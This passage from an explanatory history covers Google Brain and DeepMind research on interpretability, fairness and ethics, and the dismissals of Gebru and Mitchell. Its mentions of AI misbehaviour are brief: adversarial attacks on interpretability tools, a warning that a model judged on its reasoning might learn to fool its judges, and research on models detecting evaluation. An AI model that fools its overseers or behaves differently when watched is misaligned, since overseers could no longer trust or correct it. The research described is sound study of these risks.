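A picture of what excites a unit also doesn't show whether the unit affects the final answer. In *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018), Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues estimated this effect by multiplying the unit's activation by the rate at which the output rises with that activation. If the activation is 2 and the rate is 0.3, the unit contributes about 0.6. This let them estimate, for example, how much a floppy-ear detector contributed to the label "Labrador retriever". The method treats the rest of the network as linear, an assumption that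 is safest between neighbouring layers. Kim later co-wrote *Don't trust your eyes* (2024), which questioned the reliability of such pictures, known as feature visualisations.

### A direction for stripes

*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV), a method that starts with a concept the user chooses rather than with the network's units. TCAV can estimate whether stripes matter when a network labels a picture "zebra", even if nobody trained the network to recognise stripes.

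The user collects a set of pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures, and runs both through the network. At a chosen layer, each picture produces a list of activations, which can be treated as a point in space. A linear classifier then finds a boundary between the points from the striped pictures and those from the random ones. The concept activation vector, v, has length 1 and is perpendicular to this boundary, pointing towards the striped side.

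Next, the user takes pictures of zebras and calculates, for each one, whether a small move in the direction v would raise the network's zebra score. If h is that score as a function of the layer's activations, its rate of change is

S = ∇h · v.

Suppose a layer has only two units and the direction for stripes is v = (0.8, 0.6). If the gradient for one zebra picture is (0.5, −0.2), then S = 0.5 × 0.8 − 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.28, so more stripiness would raise the model's zebra score. For another picture with a gradient of (0.1, −0.4), S is −0.16, so more stripiness would lower it. The TCAV score is the fraction of zebra pictures for which S is positive. If S is positive for 80 of 100 pictures, the TCAV score is 0.8. The TCAV score doesn't reflect the size of each effect, so a score of 0.8 doesn't mean that stripes account for 80% of the decision.

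Even a meaningless set of pictures produces a direction, so Kim and colleagues repeated the procedure, typically 500 times, with different random pictures. They kept a concept only if its scores differed reliably from 0.5. At one layer, this test ruled out dots, which had seemed important for zebras.

The method also found unintended associations with sex and race, neither of which was among the network's labels. The concept "female" was highly relevant to the label "apron", and the label "ping-pong ball" was sensitive to race. In a model that graded diabetic eye disease from 0 to 4, aneurysms had a fairly high score for grade 1, even though they are typical of a higher grade. The model often mistook grade 1 for grade 2, and a doctor who saw the result wanted the model to give aneurysms less weight at grade 1.

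To check TCAV against a known answer, the team trained networks on pictures whose captions were sometimes wrong. They then removed the captions and measured how much accuracy fell, which showed roughly how much each network had relied on them. TCAV scores closely matched these results. The team also showed 50 people saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affected a network's answer. Participants correctly judged whether the picture or the caption had mattered more only 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They were about as likely to be very confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

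TCAV can only test concepts that somebody thinks of and can illustrate. Its directions may also pick up more than the user intended. When Kim and colleagues defined a concept with photographs of chief executives and ranked pictures of stripes by their similarity to it, pinstripes ranked highest. A hostile user can exploit such weaknesses, and *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification* (2021) describes adversarial attacks on TCAV and similar tools.

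### Explanations that ignore the model

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) found in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that some of the maps hardly depended on the network they were supposed to explain. This was a more basic problem than people misreading the maps, which better training might have fixed. The co-authors included Kim and Ian Goodfellow, who had led the 2014 work on adversarial examples.

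The main test checks whether a saliency map depends on what the network has learned. The researcher makes a map, replaces the weights of the network's top layer with random numbers and makes the map again, then continues down through the layers until the whole network is random. A map that explains the trained network should change a great deal. If it stays the same, it can't help anyone find a fault in the model.

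| Method | How it scores pixels | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | How fast the class score changes with each pixel | Passed |
| GradCAM | How fast the class score changes with the last convolutional layer's output | Passed |
| Guided backpropagation | The gradient, with negative values set to zero on the way back through the network | Failed |
| Guided GradCAM | GradCAM multiplied by guided backpropagation | Failed |
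| Gradient × input | The gradient multiplied by the pixel's value | Mixed |
| Integrated gradients | The gradient averaged between a baseline picture and the real one, multiplied by the difference between them | Mixed |

The maps from guided backpropagation looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines and needs no training. People had found the maps convincing because the outline of a bird is a plausible explanation for the label "bird".

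The mixed results show the risk of judging maps by eye. Multiplying by the input keeps the outline of the picture whatever the weights are. On a handwritten digit with a background of zeros, for instance, the product is zero everywhere except on the digit. The maps from gradient × input and integrated gradients therefore still looked right after several layers were randomized. But the random weights had scrambled which pixels counted for or against the label, so the correlation with the original map fell to zero once the signs were included.

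In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels in the training data. The network memorised them, reaching over 95% accuracy on the training pictures, but did no better than chance on new ones. Guided backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten zero, as if the network had learned what a zero was. Passing both tests doesn't make a map correct, since a map can depend on the model and still misrepresent it. But the weight test takes little compute and is still used. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), for example, applied it to a newer kind of image classifier.

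### Safety, curiosity or product trust

In 2015, Mordvintsev and colleagues studied neural networks mostly out of curiosity. They wrote that "we actually understand surprisingly little of why certain models work". They hoped to improve networks and check what the networks had learned, and wondered whether artists might use the pictures they generated. They did not mention dangers from advanced AI.

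By 2018 Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues gave a wider set of reasons for the work, including confidence about how models "will behave in the real-world", finding bias and "scientific curiosity". They ended with the hope of "fair, safe, and aligned AI systems". Researchers often add a worthy purpose to a paper, so such phrases are weak evidence of an interest in safety. Their thanks to Dario Amodei, Paul Christiano and others for conversations about how interpretability relates to safety are stronger evidence. They also proposed that people could judge a model's internal reasoning as well as its answers during training, and warned that the model might then learn to fool its judges, which is a concern for someone who expects AI to become much more capable.

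In Quanta Magazine's *A New Approach to Understanding How Machines Think* (2019), Kim distinguished interpretability for science from "interpretability for responsible AI", her main interest. She compared a model to a chainsaw, which people can use safely without knowing how it works if the manual tells them what to avoid. The interviewer asked whether TCAV was about creating trust. Kim said it was not, because people are easily fooled into trusting things, and that the goal was "to tell you if a system is not safe to use".

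Kim's work still suited Google's commercial interests. She pointed out that the company already had many models that were not designed to be interpretable and were unlikely to be replaced, so it needed a method that worked on finished models. According to TWIML's *Been Kim*, TCAV was featured at Google I/O, the company's developer conference, in 2019. Brain's leaders also had little reason to object to Olah's research, and he and his colleagues thanked Jeff Dean and Greg Corrado for "the supportive environment". Interpretability was easy for the laboratory to support because the same research could satisfy curiosity, improve safety and lead to better products.

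### DeepMind in the same years

DeepMind's founders had stated a reason for wanting to see inside AI systems. *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, by Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), is DeepMind's closest counterpart to Brain's papers. It borrows a method from neuroscience, where researchers study parts of a brain by observing what happens when they are damaged. Morcos and colleagues deleted units from image classifiers, one at a time and in groups, and measured how much performance fell.

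Two weeks after "The Building Blocks of Interpretability" was published, Morcos and Barrett (2018) reported in a post, *Understanding deep learning through neuron deletion*, that units with an obvious meaning, such as those active only for cats, were no more important than confusing ones. This is awkward for feature visualisation, which gets its clearest pictures from units with an obvious meaning. Olah had noticed confusing units too, but the DeepMind team measured their importance by deleting them. They also found that deleting units did more harm to networks that had memorised their training pictures than to networks that could classify new ones, so deletion can help reveal memorisation.

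Morcos and Barrett, at DeepMind, said that understanding networks was critical for explaining the networks' decisions, and that they hoped to build "more intelligent and general systems". They did not mention safety. On this evidence, the motive that Olah and his colleagues at Brain gave in the same month was closer to DeepMind's founding safety mission than DeepMind's own stated motive was.

This comparison sets Brain's best-known interpretability work of 2015–2018 against one prominent DeepMind paper, and a full count of each laboratory's publications might narrow the gap. Researchers at Brain and DeepMind also worked together, with colleagues at Berkeley, on the paper that showed networks can memorise random labels. Both Morcos and Adebayo built on that finding.

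Even so, Brain's record shows that a laboratory could do important early work on interpretability without a safety mission. Part of the explanation may be technical, since Brain worked heavily on image classifiers, and pictures are easy to show people, while DeepMind specialised in programs that learn to act. DeepMind took up the subject later. MATS's *Thomas McGrath* lists interpretability of language models and of AlphaZero, a game-playing program, among his work at DeepMind between 2019 and 2023. Kim also co-wrote a paper on extracting new concepts from AlphaZero and teaching them to people, so Brain's expertise eventually reached DeepMind's systems.

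### After Brain

At OpenAI, Olah helped reverse-engineer CLIP, a model that connects pictures with text. His team found units that responded to an idea such as romance in both images and words.

In 2021 he co-founded the AI company Anthropic and set up its interpretability team, which turned to studying the Transformer, a network design from Brain. According to Sizzltek's *Mechanistic interpretability*, the team worked out how small transformers continue a repeated sequence. If "Been Kim" appears early in a text and "Been" comes up again later, one part of the network finds what followed the first "Been" and raises the probability of "Kim". The aim of this approach, called mechanistic interpretability, is to recover the steps of a network's computation.

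Brain's lack of a safety mission may have made it a worse place for someone who wanted a whole group devoted to interpretability for safety. A laboratory with such a mission would have had more reason to build a group around Olah, and his manager and Dean evidently did not think Google could match what he would find elsewhere. But he may not have left Brain for that reason, since he also left OpenAI, which did have a safety team, after a shorter stay. Nor did the lack of a mission drive out everyone who studied interpretability. Kim still wrote as a Brain researcher in *Been Kim*, an essay looking ahead to 2023.

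Neel Nanda brought some of Olah's influence back to Google. He had worked with Olah at Anthropic and, according to AXRP (2023), was about to join DeepMind's language model interpretability team in early 2023. He went on to lead Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, which has since moved away from trying to fully reverse-engineer models. In *Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds*, an interview recorded in July 2025, he said that the hope of full understanding "hasn't really panned out". He thought models were too messy to understand well enough for robust safety guarantees, but that partial understanding was already useful.

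The team's new approach, set out in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, is to choose a proxy task, a measurable problem on today's models that stands in for a safety goal, and try the simplest methods first. Under this approach, researchers would invent something more complicated only if those fail. Nanda (2025) supported this in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* with a case from Anthropic, where researchers were studying whether a Claude model could tell when it was being evaluated. Simple steering, which pushes a model's activations in a chosen direction, worked better than complex methods.

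Another simple method on the list is the probe, a small classifier that detects a concept from a model's activations. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that he had become "a big convert to probes". Kim and colleagues used a very similar classifier in 2017 to find a direction for stripes in a model's activations. They took the idea from earlier research, some of it done outside Google.

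## Fairness research and model documentation

TCAV can show that a network associates aprons with women, but it can't determine whether a system treats women unfairly. Between 2016 and 2020, Google researchers proposed a mathematical test of fairness, a standard form for describing a model, and a procedure for auditing a system before release. During the same period, DeepMind became involved in a dispute over hospital records and set up a unit to study ethics.

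### Equality of opportunity

A bank might use a program to predict which applicants will repay a loan. It could try to avoid racial discrimination by hiding each applicant's race from the program, but other facts, such as the languages spoken at home, can reveal it. Or the bank could approve the same share of applicants from every group, a rule called demographic parity. It could satisfy that rule while choosing carefully in one group and carelessly in another. And if the groups repay at different rates, the bank would break the rule even if it predicted perfectly and approved exactly the applicants who would repay.

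Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, proposed comparing only the people who would repay. Let A be an applicant's group, Y = 1 mean that the applicant would repay, and Ŷ = 1 mean that the program approves the loan. The program satisfies equality of opportunity if

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0, Y = 1) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1, Y = 1).

Each side is a true positive rate, the share of a group's good borrowers whom the program approves. A perfect predictor always passes the test. A stricter test, equalized odds, also requires the program to approve the same share of each group's defaulters.

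Suppose a blue group and an orange group each include 100 applicants who would repay, and the program approves 80 of them in the blue group and 60 in the orange group. The true positive rates are 0.8 and 0.6, so the program fails. The bank can make the rates equal by changing the minimum credit score for one group or both.

The cost depends on who is close to the cut-offs. In an online demonstration, Wattenberg, Viégas and Hardt, in *Attacking discrimination with smarter machine learning*, assumed that a bank gains $300 on each loan that a customer repays and loses $700 on each default. A loan is then worth making only if the chance of repayment is above 70%. With those figures and some invented applicants near the cut-offs, the bank's choices might look like this:

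| Change | Loans to good borrowers | Loans to defaulters | Effect on profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower the orange cut-off until both rates are 0.8 | 20 more | 12 more | −$2,400 |
| Raise the blue cut-off until both rates are 0.6 | 20 fewer | 5 fewer | −$2,500 |
| Move both cut-offs until both rates are 0.7 | 10 more orange, 10 fewer blue | 5 more orange, 4 fewer blue | −$700 |

Moving both cut-offs costs the bank the least because the orange applicants it adds almost met its standard and the blue applicants it drops barely met it, but ten good blue borrowers lose their loans. Raising only the blue cut-off would pass the test without helping anyone in the orange group.

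Hardt and his co-authors used 301,536 American credit scores from 2003 to estimate how much fairness criteria would cost a lender. They assumed that lending was profitable when an applicant had at least an 82% chance of avoiding default. A single cut-off for everyone kept 99.3% of the maximum profit, but black applicants who would not default were much less likely to qualify than white or Asian ones. Equality of opportunity kept 92.8%, equalized odds 80.2% and demographic parity 69.8%. Equalized odds was expensive because the lender had to classify every group as inaccurately as the one it found hardest to predict. The order can change with the data, and in the simulation by Wattenberg and colleagues, equality of opportunity was slightly less profitable than demographic parity.

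Under the test, poor predictions about a minority cost the lender money, which gives it a reason to collect better data. However, the test can't show why groups differ. One lender might mark people down using a proxy for race, while another might use wealth, which affects repayment directly and also differs between races. Hardt and colleagues constructed versions of these two cases with identical statistics for race, score and repayment, so no test that uses only those statistics could tell them apart. The records of who repaid may also be biased. The team therefore treated a failed test as a reason to investigate, and did not accept a pass as proof of fairness. A lender that followed the method would also need to know applicants' race and apply different cut-offs to each race, which may be illegal.

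The paper counts as Brain's, though Brain shares the credit. Hardt (2016) announced it in *Equality of Opportunity in Machine Learning* as a member of the Google Brain team, while Eric Price worked at the University of Texas at Austin and Nathan Srebro at the Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago. The names are listed alphabetically, so their order doesn't indicate who led the work.

### Model cards

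A company that adopts someone else's model may not know how well it works for different groups of people. In *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) proposed that developers publish a model card, a one- or two-page document, with each model they release. Eight of the nine authors worked at Google, and the ninth, Inioluwa Deborah Raji, was at the University of Toronto. Margaret Mitchell of the Ethical AI team led the paper, so it counts as Brain's work.

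Mitchell and her co-authors divided the card into nine sections and filled one in for a program that detects smiles in photographs:

| Section | What the developer discloses | Card for the smile detector |
|---|---|---|
| Model details | Maker, date, version, type and licence | Version 1 of a neural network by researchers at Google and the University of Toronto, 2018 |
| Intended use | Expected uses and users, and unsuitable uses | Finding smiling photos or giving details to blind people, but not detecting emotion |
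| Factors | Groups, equipment and conditions that may affect performance | Results by age and gender, but not by race, skin type, camera or lighting |
| Metrics | Measures of error and the reasons for choosing them | Four error rates |
| Evaluation data | Data used for testing, and why | Test photographs from CelebA, a public collection of celebrity faces |
| Training data | The same details if possible, or at least the mix of groups | Training photographs from CelebA |
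| Quantitative analyses | Results for each group and for combinations of groups | Most false smiles among older men, and more missed smiles among men than women |
| Ethical considerations | Sensitive data, risks and steps to reduce them | The faces belong to public figures |
| Caveats and recommendations | Remaining gaps | Test by skin type and with more than two genders |

A higher rate of missed smiles means a lower true positive rate, so the detector fails the equality of opportunity test for men. The card also includes a warning for buyers, who could easily mistake a smile detector for a tool that reads people's feelings.

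Mitchell and colleagues used a lawsuit against General Motors that failed in 1976 to explain the need to examine combinations of groups. The judges reasoned that the company could not be discriminating against black women, because it hired many women and many black people. But the women it hired were white secretaries, and the black people it hired were men in factory jobs. Separate figures for race and sex would not have shown the problem.

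The main weakness of a model card is that developers report on their own work. They can keep training data and methods secret, and may choose tests that make the model look good. Mitchell and colleagues admitted that a card's accuracy depends on the integrity of whoever writes it, and recommended outside audits as well. The format also does not require a company to finish the card before releasing the model, and Google later released Gemini models before publishing their cards.

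Other developers adopted model cards. *What's documented in AI?* (2024) analysed 32,000 of them and found that they moderately affected how often people downloaded models. *Model Reporting for Certifiable AI* (2023) adapted the cards to help developers comply with European regulation, and noted that larger corporations were their main users. The cards' wide influence doesn't show that models became fairer.

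### An audit before release

*Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020) proposes a framework for companies to check their systems before anyone outside can be harmed. The framework, SMACTR, is named after its five stages: scoping, mapping, artifact collection, testing and reflection. The paper illustrates it with an imaginary consultancy and two imaginary clients, one that wants a photo booth that takes a picture when the customer smiles and another that wants a program to screen reports of child abuse.

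During scoping, the auditors read the product plan, compare it with the company's stated principles and assess who might be harmed. The booth seems likely to do little worse than annoy customers, but an error in the screening program could break up a family or leave a child in danger.

During the mapping stage, the auditors identify everyone involved and interview the engineers. They also begin a failure modes and effects analysis, a safety engineering method that lists the ways a product could fail and the consequences. The analysis shows that the booth might exclude autistic people and people from cultures with different smiling habits.

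In the next stage, artifact collection, the auditors check the paperwork. The product team should supply a model card and a datasheet, which is a similar document about the data. During testing, the auditors try to make the system fail and rank the risks by likelihood and severity.

During reflection, the auditors compare the results with the company's principles, agree on fixes with the engineers and write a final report. The engineers might train the smile detector on more varied faces and leave the automatic trigger off unless a customer turns it on. The company might cancel the child-abuse program.

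Under SMACTR, internal auditors can see training data and unfinished models that outsiders can't, and in some cases they can make a product team write missing documents. They can recommend changes or cancellation, but the company's leaders decide. The framework applies only after someone has chosen to hold an audit, and it sets no level of unfairness that would automatically stop a release. Internal financial auditors usually have similar limits, but they work alongside outside auditors and regulators. Raji and colleagues acknowledged that internal auditors share their employer's interests, and that an audit could become a way to protect the company's reputation.

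Members of Google's Ethical AI team met resistance even when they did not claim a veto. Bloomberg's *Google Turmoil Exposes Cracks Long in Making for Top AI Watchdog* reports that in spring 2020 Gebru wanted to study whether skin tone affected how well self-driving cars detected pedestrians. She planned to use data that Waymo, Google's sister company, had made public. Google's lawyers asked the researchers to speak to Waymo first, and it took months of meetings before they could proceed. Waymo said it wanted the conclusions to be reliable. If a study of public data could be delayed for months, an audit of an unreleased product would have needed strong backing from management.

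Whose work SMACTR was is less clear. Raji, by then a fellow at the non-profit Partnership on AI, shared first authorship with Andrew Smart of Google. Gebru and Mitchell were co-authors but did not lead the work. The paper lists Smart's employer but not his team, so it is safest to call the framework Google's work, with help from Brain.

### DeepMind and the Royal Free

DeepMind did not give enough attention to present harms when it started working with hospitals. On 30 September 2015 the Royal Free, a National Health Service (NHS) trust in London, signed an agreement that gave DeepMind about 1.6 million partial patient records. According to Inside Privacy, they included identifying information about people who had come for treatment in the previous five years. The purpose was to test Streams, an app that alerts hospital staff to acute kidney injury.

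*New Scientist* revealed the extent of the data sharing in spring 2016. medConfidential, a medical privacy campaign group, then complained to the Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data protection regulator. The hospital and DeepMind rewrote their deal that November. Fiona Caldicott, the National Data Guardian for health, advised the regulator that the legal justification for sharing the records was not valid, according to ITPro's *Data guardian criticises DeepMind data sharing with NHS*.

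In July 2017 the regulator, the ICO, ruled that the Royal Free had broken the Data Protection Act. Its *Royal Free* (2017) faulted the hospital for not adequately telling patients that it would use their data in the test. In a letter quoted by Digital Health, the commissioner, Elizabeth Denham, also found the number of records excessive. She said that someone who goes to an emergency department would not expect another organisation to use their records to test an app.

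The regulator asked the Royal Free to establish a proper legal basis for the project, explain how it would keep patients' confidence in future trials, assess the effects on privacy and commission an audit. It did not fine the hospital, though it could have imposed up to £500,000. As SecurityWeek explained, the regulator required nothing of DeepMind because the law held the Royal Free responsible as the "data controller", while DeepMind was a "data processor" that handled the records on the hospital's instructions.

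The ruling therefore did not find that DeepMind had broken the law. Still, DeepMind (2017) accepted some blame in its response, admitting that in its hurry to achieve results it had underestimated the complexity of the NHS and the rules on patient data. The company's founding concern about superintelligent machines had not led it to take enough care with medical records, a familiar issue.

### The Ethics and Society unit

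DeepMind announced a research unit on ethics three months after the ruling. *Why we launched DeepMind Ethics & Society* (Legassick and Harding, 2017) said the unit would help technologists put ethics into practice and help society anticipate and direct AI's effects. The announcement cited Julia Angwin's reporting on racism in criminal justice algorithms, which examined harm from AI already in use.

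*DeepMind's new AI ethics unit is the company's next big move* (Temperton, 2017) reported that the unit had about eight staff and six unpaid outside fellows, and expected to grow to about 25 staff within a year. Its subjects included fairness, privacy, jobs, accountability and the management of AI risk. One fellow was Nick Bostrom, better known for his work on superintelligence. The unit was separate from the ethics board that Google had promised when it bought DeepMind.

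Temperton reported that the unit had been in development for 18 months, which puts its start around April 2016. That was more than a year before the ruling, so the unit probably did not begin as a response to it. The first press reports appeared at about the time development began, and DeepMind may have been reacting to them or may already have been planning the unit.

DeepMind's plans are better evidence of its interests than of its achievements. BrainStation's *DeepMind's New Research Team is Diving into AI Ethics* reported that DeepMind would publish original research online from 2018. DeepMind also agreed to help the Royal Society (2017) organise public lectures that year on AI and its effects on society. Lectures can inform the public, but unlike model cards, they don't give engineers a method to apply to their own systems.

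### Present harms and future harms

People often think of Brain as the laboratory that worked on present harms and DeepMind as the one that worried about future ones. The description of Brain has good support. Brain produced a fairness test and a form of documentation that other people could use, and its researchers contributed to a detailed auditing method. By the end of 2017, DeepMind had only just opened its ethics unit and had produced nothing as influential in this area.

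Brain's researchers worked on future risks from AI as well as present harms. The best example of their work on future risks is "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", which appeared four months before Hardt and his co-authors, also at Brain, published their fairness test.

The best counterexample at DeepMind is the Ethics and Society unit, since most of its subjects concerned AI already in use or soon to be. *AI for everyone*, a DeepMind podcast episode on how people might misuse AI, featured the unit's co-leader Verity Harding and two DeepMind researchers, William Isaac and Silvia Chiappa. Its recommended reading included an investigation of bias in criminal sentencing. The episode shows interest in present harms, though it is weaker evidence than a body of published research would be.

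The origins of the two groups may explain more about them than their research subjects do. DeepMind announced its unit with leaders, themes and a hiring target. Google's Ethical AI team also dates from 2017, but it started when two colleagues asked Mitchell to be their manager. Alex Hanna, a researcher on the team, said it existed because Mitchell had pushed for it. These origins fit the former Brain employee's description of DeepMind as top-down and Brain as bottom-up.

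Much of Brain's lead seems to come from hiring people who had already chosen to work on fairness. Mitchell joined Google from Microsoft in 2016 and worked on fairness from the start. Hardt had co-written a paper on the subject in 2012. Gebru was well known for research on how face-recognition products performed on darker skin before she arrived in September 2018. Brain's leaders still deserve some credit, because Jeff Dean personally helped recruit Gebru and later approved more staff for the team.

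### Whether the papers changed products

*Putting Fairness Principles into Practice*, a Google case study, is the clearest example of research reaching a product. It applied equality of opportunity to a classifier already in production. The researchers had to adapt the test because the kinds of cases the classifier received differed between groups. Bank loans had made the idea easy to explain, but they were less relevant to Google, which said it did not use credit scores in its products.

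Perspective, a tool that scores how toxic an online comment is, also became fairer. Some users noticed that the first version performed badly on comments containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian". Its developers at Jigsaw, another Google group, reduced the problem in later versions. Mitchell and her co-authors wrote an example model card covering the first version and a later one, so the card documented the improvement but didn't cause it. They argued that a card at launch might have helped the developers find the fault sooner.

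Members of the Ethical AI team told Bloomberg that Google followed some of their suggestions and resisted several others. Mitchell asked colleagues to call a technology "facial analysis" because she considered "facial recognition" less accurate, but she had to bring in people two levels above her before they took the request seriously. At DeepMind, the changes to the Royal Free deal followed a journalist's report and an outside complaint, and did not result from the company's own ethics research.

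Gebru sometimes relied on outside pressure too. She told Bloomberg that when the team could not influence Google internally, it would publish a paper, wait for it to attract attention, and hope the attention would change things at Google. The strategy depended on Google's permission to publish, and a dispute over a paper ended Gebru's time at the company in December 2020.

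## The dismissals of Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell

Gebru's last dispute at Google concerned a paper about language models, programs that learn from large collections of text to predict which words are likely to appear. Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) asked in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* whether such models could be too big. Gebru co-led the paper with Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, so it counts as Brain's work even though the published version names no Google author. The subject mattered to Google because, according to Fortune (2020), its search engine already used a large language model.

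### The case against ever larger models

Language models had grown quickly. BERT, which Google introduced in 2018, had 340 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and was trained on 16 gigabytes of text. Switch-C, a Google model from 2021, had 1.57 trillion parameters and was trained on 745 gigabytes. Bender and colleagues asked what burdens this growth created, who bore them and whether researchers still knew what was in the data.

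Bender and colleagues cited estimates by Emma Strubell and her colleagues that developing one translation model, including an automated search for the best design, had emitted about 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide. An average person is responsible for about 5 tonnes a year. Raising a translation system's score by 0.1 on BLEU, a standard measure of quality, could cost an extra $150,000 in computing. Bender and colleagues argued that the people harmed by the growth of language models often don't benefit from it. Rising seas threaten the Maldives, for example, but laboratories were building ever larger models for English and none for Dhivehi, the country's language.

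Collecting more text does not guarantee a wider range of views. OpenAI trained GPT-2 on web pages that Reddit users had linked to, and a 2016 survey found that 67% of Reddit's American users were men and 64% were between 18 and 29. For GPT-3, OpenAI favoured web pages that resembled GPT-2's data, which preserved the same skew. Filters can also remove the wrong text. A dataset that Google used for Switch-C excluded every page containing any of about 400 "bad" words, most of them related to sex. Some of those words are common on sites that gay and transgender people run for themselves, so the filter probably removed many of their discussions along with the pornography.

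A model also preserves the attitudes of the period its data come from. As the Black Lives Matter movement grew, Wikipedia's editors wrote more about police shootings and revised their articles on earlier ones. A model trained on older text would not reflect these changes, and retraining is expensive.

Nobody can fix such problems without knowing what is in the data. A team that collects text first and plans to describe it later builds up what Bender and colleagues called "documentation debt", because the collection soon becomes too large for anyone to describe. They recommended budgeting for documentation from the start and collecting only as much text as the budget could cover. This went much further than asking for a model card, because a laboratory that followed the rule could not have used most of the web and would have had to give up on models like GPT-3.

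A "stochastic parrot" is a system that stitches words together based on patterns in its training data, without reference to meaning. People still read fluent text as if someone meant it. Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after Facebook's software translated his Arabic "good morning" as "attack them" in Hebrew. Clumsy wording can help readers notice errors, but more fluent systems give them fewer such clues. Extremists could also use fluent models to fill message boards with posts from imaginary supporters, making recruits feel they were among friends.

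The claim about meaning is the most open to doubt. Bender and colleagues reasoned that a model trained only on text has no access to what the text is about. But a network might still learn to represent facts about the world because doing so helps it predict words. The warning about trust does not depend on this point, since fluent errors can mislead readers whether or not the model understands anything.

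Bender and colleagues also considered what people would lose if the field stopped building larger models. Better language models had improved automatic captions, which help deaf people. Bender and colleagues argued that the largest models were usually too slow for live captions, and that researchers could look for other ways to improve captions. The answer is reasonable for captions, but it can't address benefits that nobody had yet foreseen.

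### How Gebru left

Gebru said she told Google's public relations and policy staff about the project before she and her co-authors started writing, and sent the paper to more than 30 researchers for comments. Sánchez García and Gasser write in *Stochastic Parrots* that Gebru and her co-authors submitted it to a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in October 2020. Google had approved the submission, but Jeff Dean, who by then ran the company's research division, later said this happened before the reviewers had given their feedback.

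In the week of 16 November, Gebru got about two and a half hours' notice of a meeting. Megan Kacholia, the Brain vice-president, told her to retract the paper by 27 November, the day after Thanksgiving. Google was also willing to let the paper go ahead without its employees' names. Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google* printed Gebru's account of what followed. She asked who had objected and what she could change. She learned that her manager could read her the feedback from a confidential document but could not tell her who had written it. She sent a detailed reply, which she said Google ignored.

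Gebru then emailed her managers, offering to take her name off the paper if they told her who had reviewed it and how, and set up a more open process for future papers. Otherwise, she would work with them on a date to leave. Data Center Dynamics described this email as unpublished, so outsiders know its terms only from other people's accounts. According to MIT Technology Review (2020), Gebru said she had asked to negotiate "a last date" after her holiday.

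She also wrote to an internal mailing list, Google Brain Women and Allies. She said that only about 14% of the organisation's hires that year were women, while her manager, Samy Bengio, had reached 39% without any incentive to do so. She told colleagues to stop writing documents about diversity because nobody was accountable for the results, and to think about putting pressure on Google from outside.

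On 2 December, while Gebru was away, Google cut off her email account and told her that it accepted her resignation immediately. It also reportedly called her message to the mailing list "inconsistent with the expectations of a Google manager". Dean emailed staff the next morning with the company's version, which differed from hers on almost every point:

| Point | Google's account | Gebru's account |
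|---|---|---|
| Notice | Reviewers need two weeks, but they received the paper a day before the deadline | Public relations and policy staff knew of the project from the start and sent no comments for two months |
| Review | A team from several departments followed the regular process and explained its decision | Managers relied on anonymous, confidential feedback and refused to discuss it |
| Content | The paper ignored research on more efficient models and on reducing bias | The authors were planning revisions, and the environmental figures came from a widely cited paper |
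| Exit | She set conditions, Google refused them, and she resigned | She had not resigned, and Google fired her |

Both accounts of the notice may be true, because telling someone about a project is different from sending them a finished paper. The complaint about missing research is harder to check. VentureBeat quoted sentences, apparently from an earlier draft, that differ from the published ones, and the authors were still editing in January 2021. The published paper discusses smaller models and tools for measuring energy use, but the draft the reviewers saw may not have.

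Dean returned to the subject at a staff meeting in February. According to BusinessLIVE's *Google to alter how it reviews research, recording reveals* (2021), he objected to citing data "off by close to a factor of a hundred". He probably meant the 284 tonnes for the translation model. If so, the true figure would be about 3 tonnes, less than an average person's emissions in a year. That would be a serious error in the paper's most memorable number, though it originated with Strubell's team. But a wrong number is normally a reason to ask for a correction, so it does not explain why Google ordered a retraction.

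Whether Gebru resigned depends partly on the wording of her unpublished email. By most accounts, she said she would leave at a later date if Google refused her conditions. Google refused, chose the date and cited a message she had sent to colleagues as a reason for acting immediately. An employer that is simply accepting a resignation doesn't need such a reason. "Dismissal" is therefore the better word, although she first raised the possibility of leaving.

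### Mitchell's dismissal

Nearly 2,700 Google employees signed an open letter supporting Gebru. It accused the company of "research censorship" and "a retaliatory firing", according to ITPro's *Fired female Google AI scientist claims she was 'constantly dehumanized'*. Some employees resigned, and AI News (2021) reported that they included David Baker, an engineering director who had been at Google for 16 years.

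Mitchell publicly criticised Google's treatment of Gebru, her co-leader. Google investigated Mitchell and dismissed her on 19 February 2021 for moving files out of the company. She had reportedly used automated scripts to search for evidence that Google had mistreated Gebru. Mitchell said on Twitter that she had acted "to raise concerns about race and gender inequity" and to speak up about Gebru's firing.

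This statement explained her motives and did not deny that she had moved the files. The remaining dispute is whether Google dismissed her for breaking its rules or for criticising it. Many employers would dismiss a manager who copied confidential files, whatever her reasons. But an employee who suspects discrimination can hardly prove it without the company's records, so a strict rule about files also protects the company from its critics. Mitchell's case is weaker evidence than Gebru's about Google's treatment of research, because the alleged offence did not involve publishing a paper.

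Mitchell also co-wrote "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots". Google ordered her to take her name off it, and when it came out in March 2021, the paper listed "Shmargaret Shmitchell" of "The Aether" among its four authors. Bender (2022), in *On the dangers of stochastic parrots*, also credited Vinodkumar Prabhakaran, Mark Díaz and Ben Hutchinson, who had worked on it at Google. Bengio, the senior manager above Gebru, resigned in April 2021. The Ethical AI team had lost him and both of its leaders in about four months.

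### Sensitive topics and a positive tone

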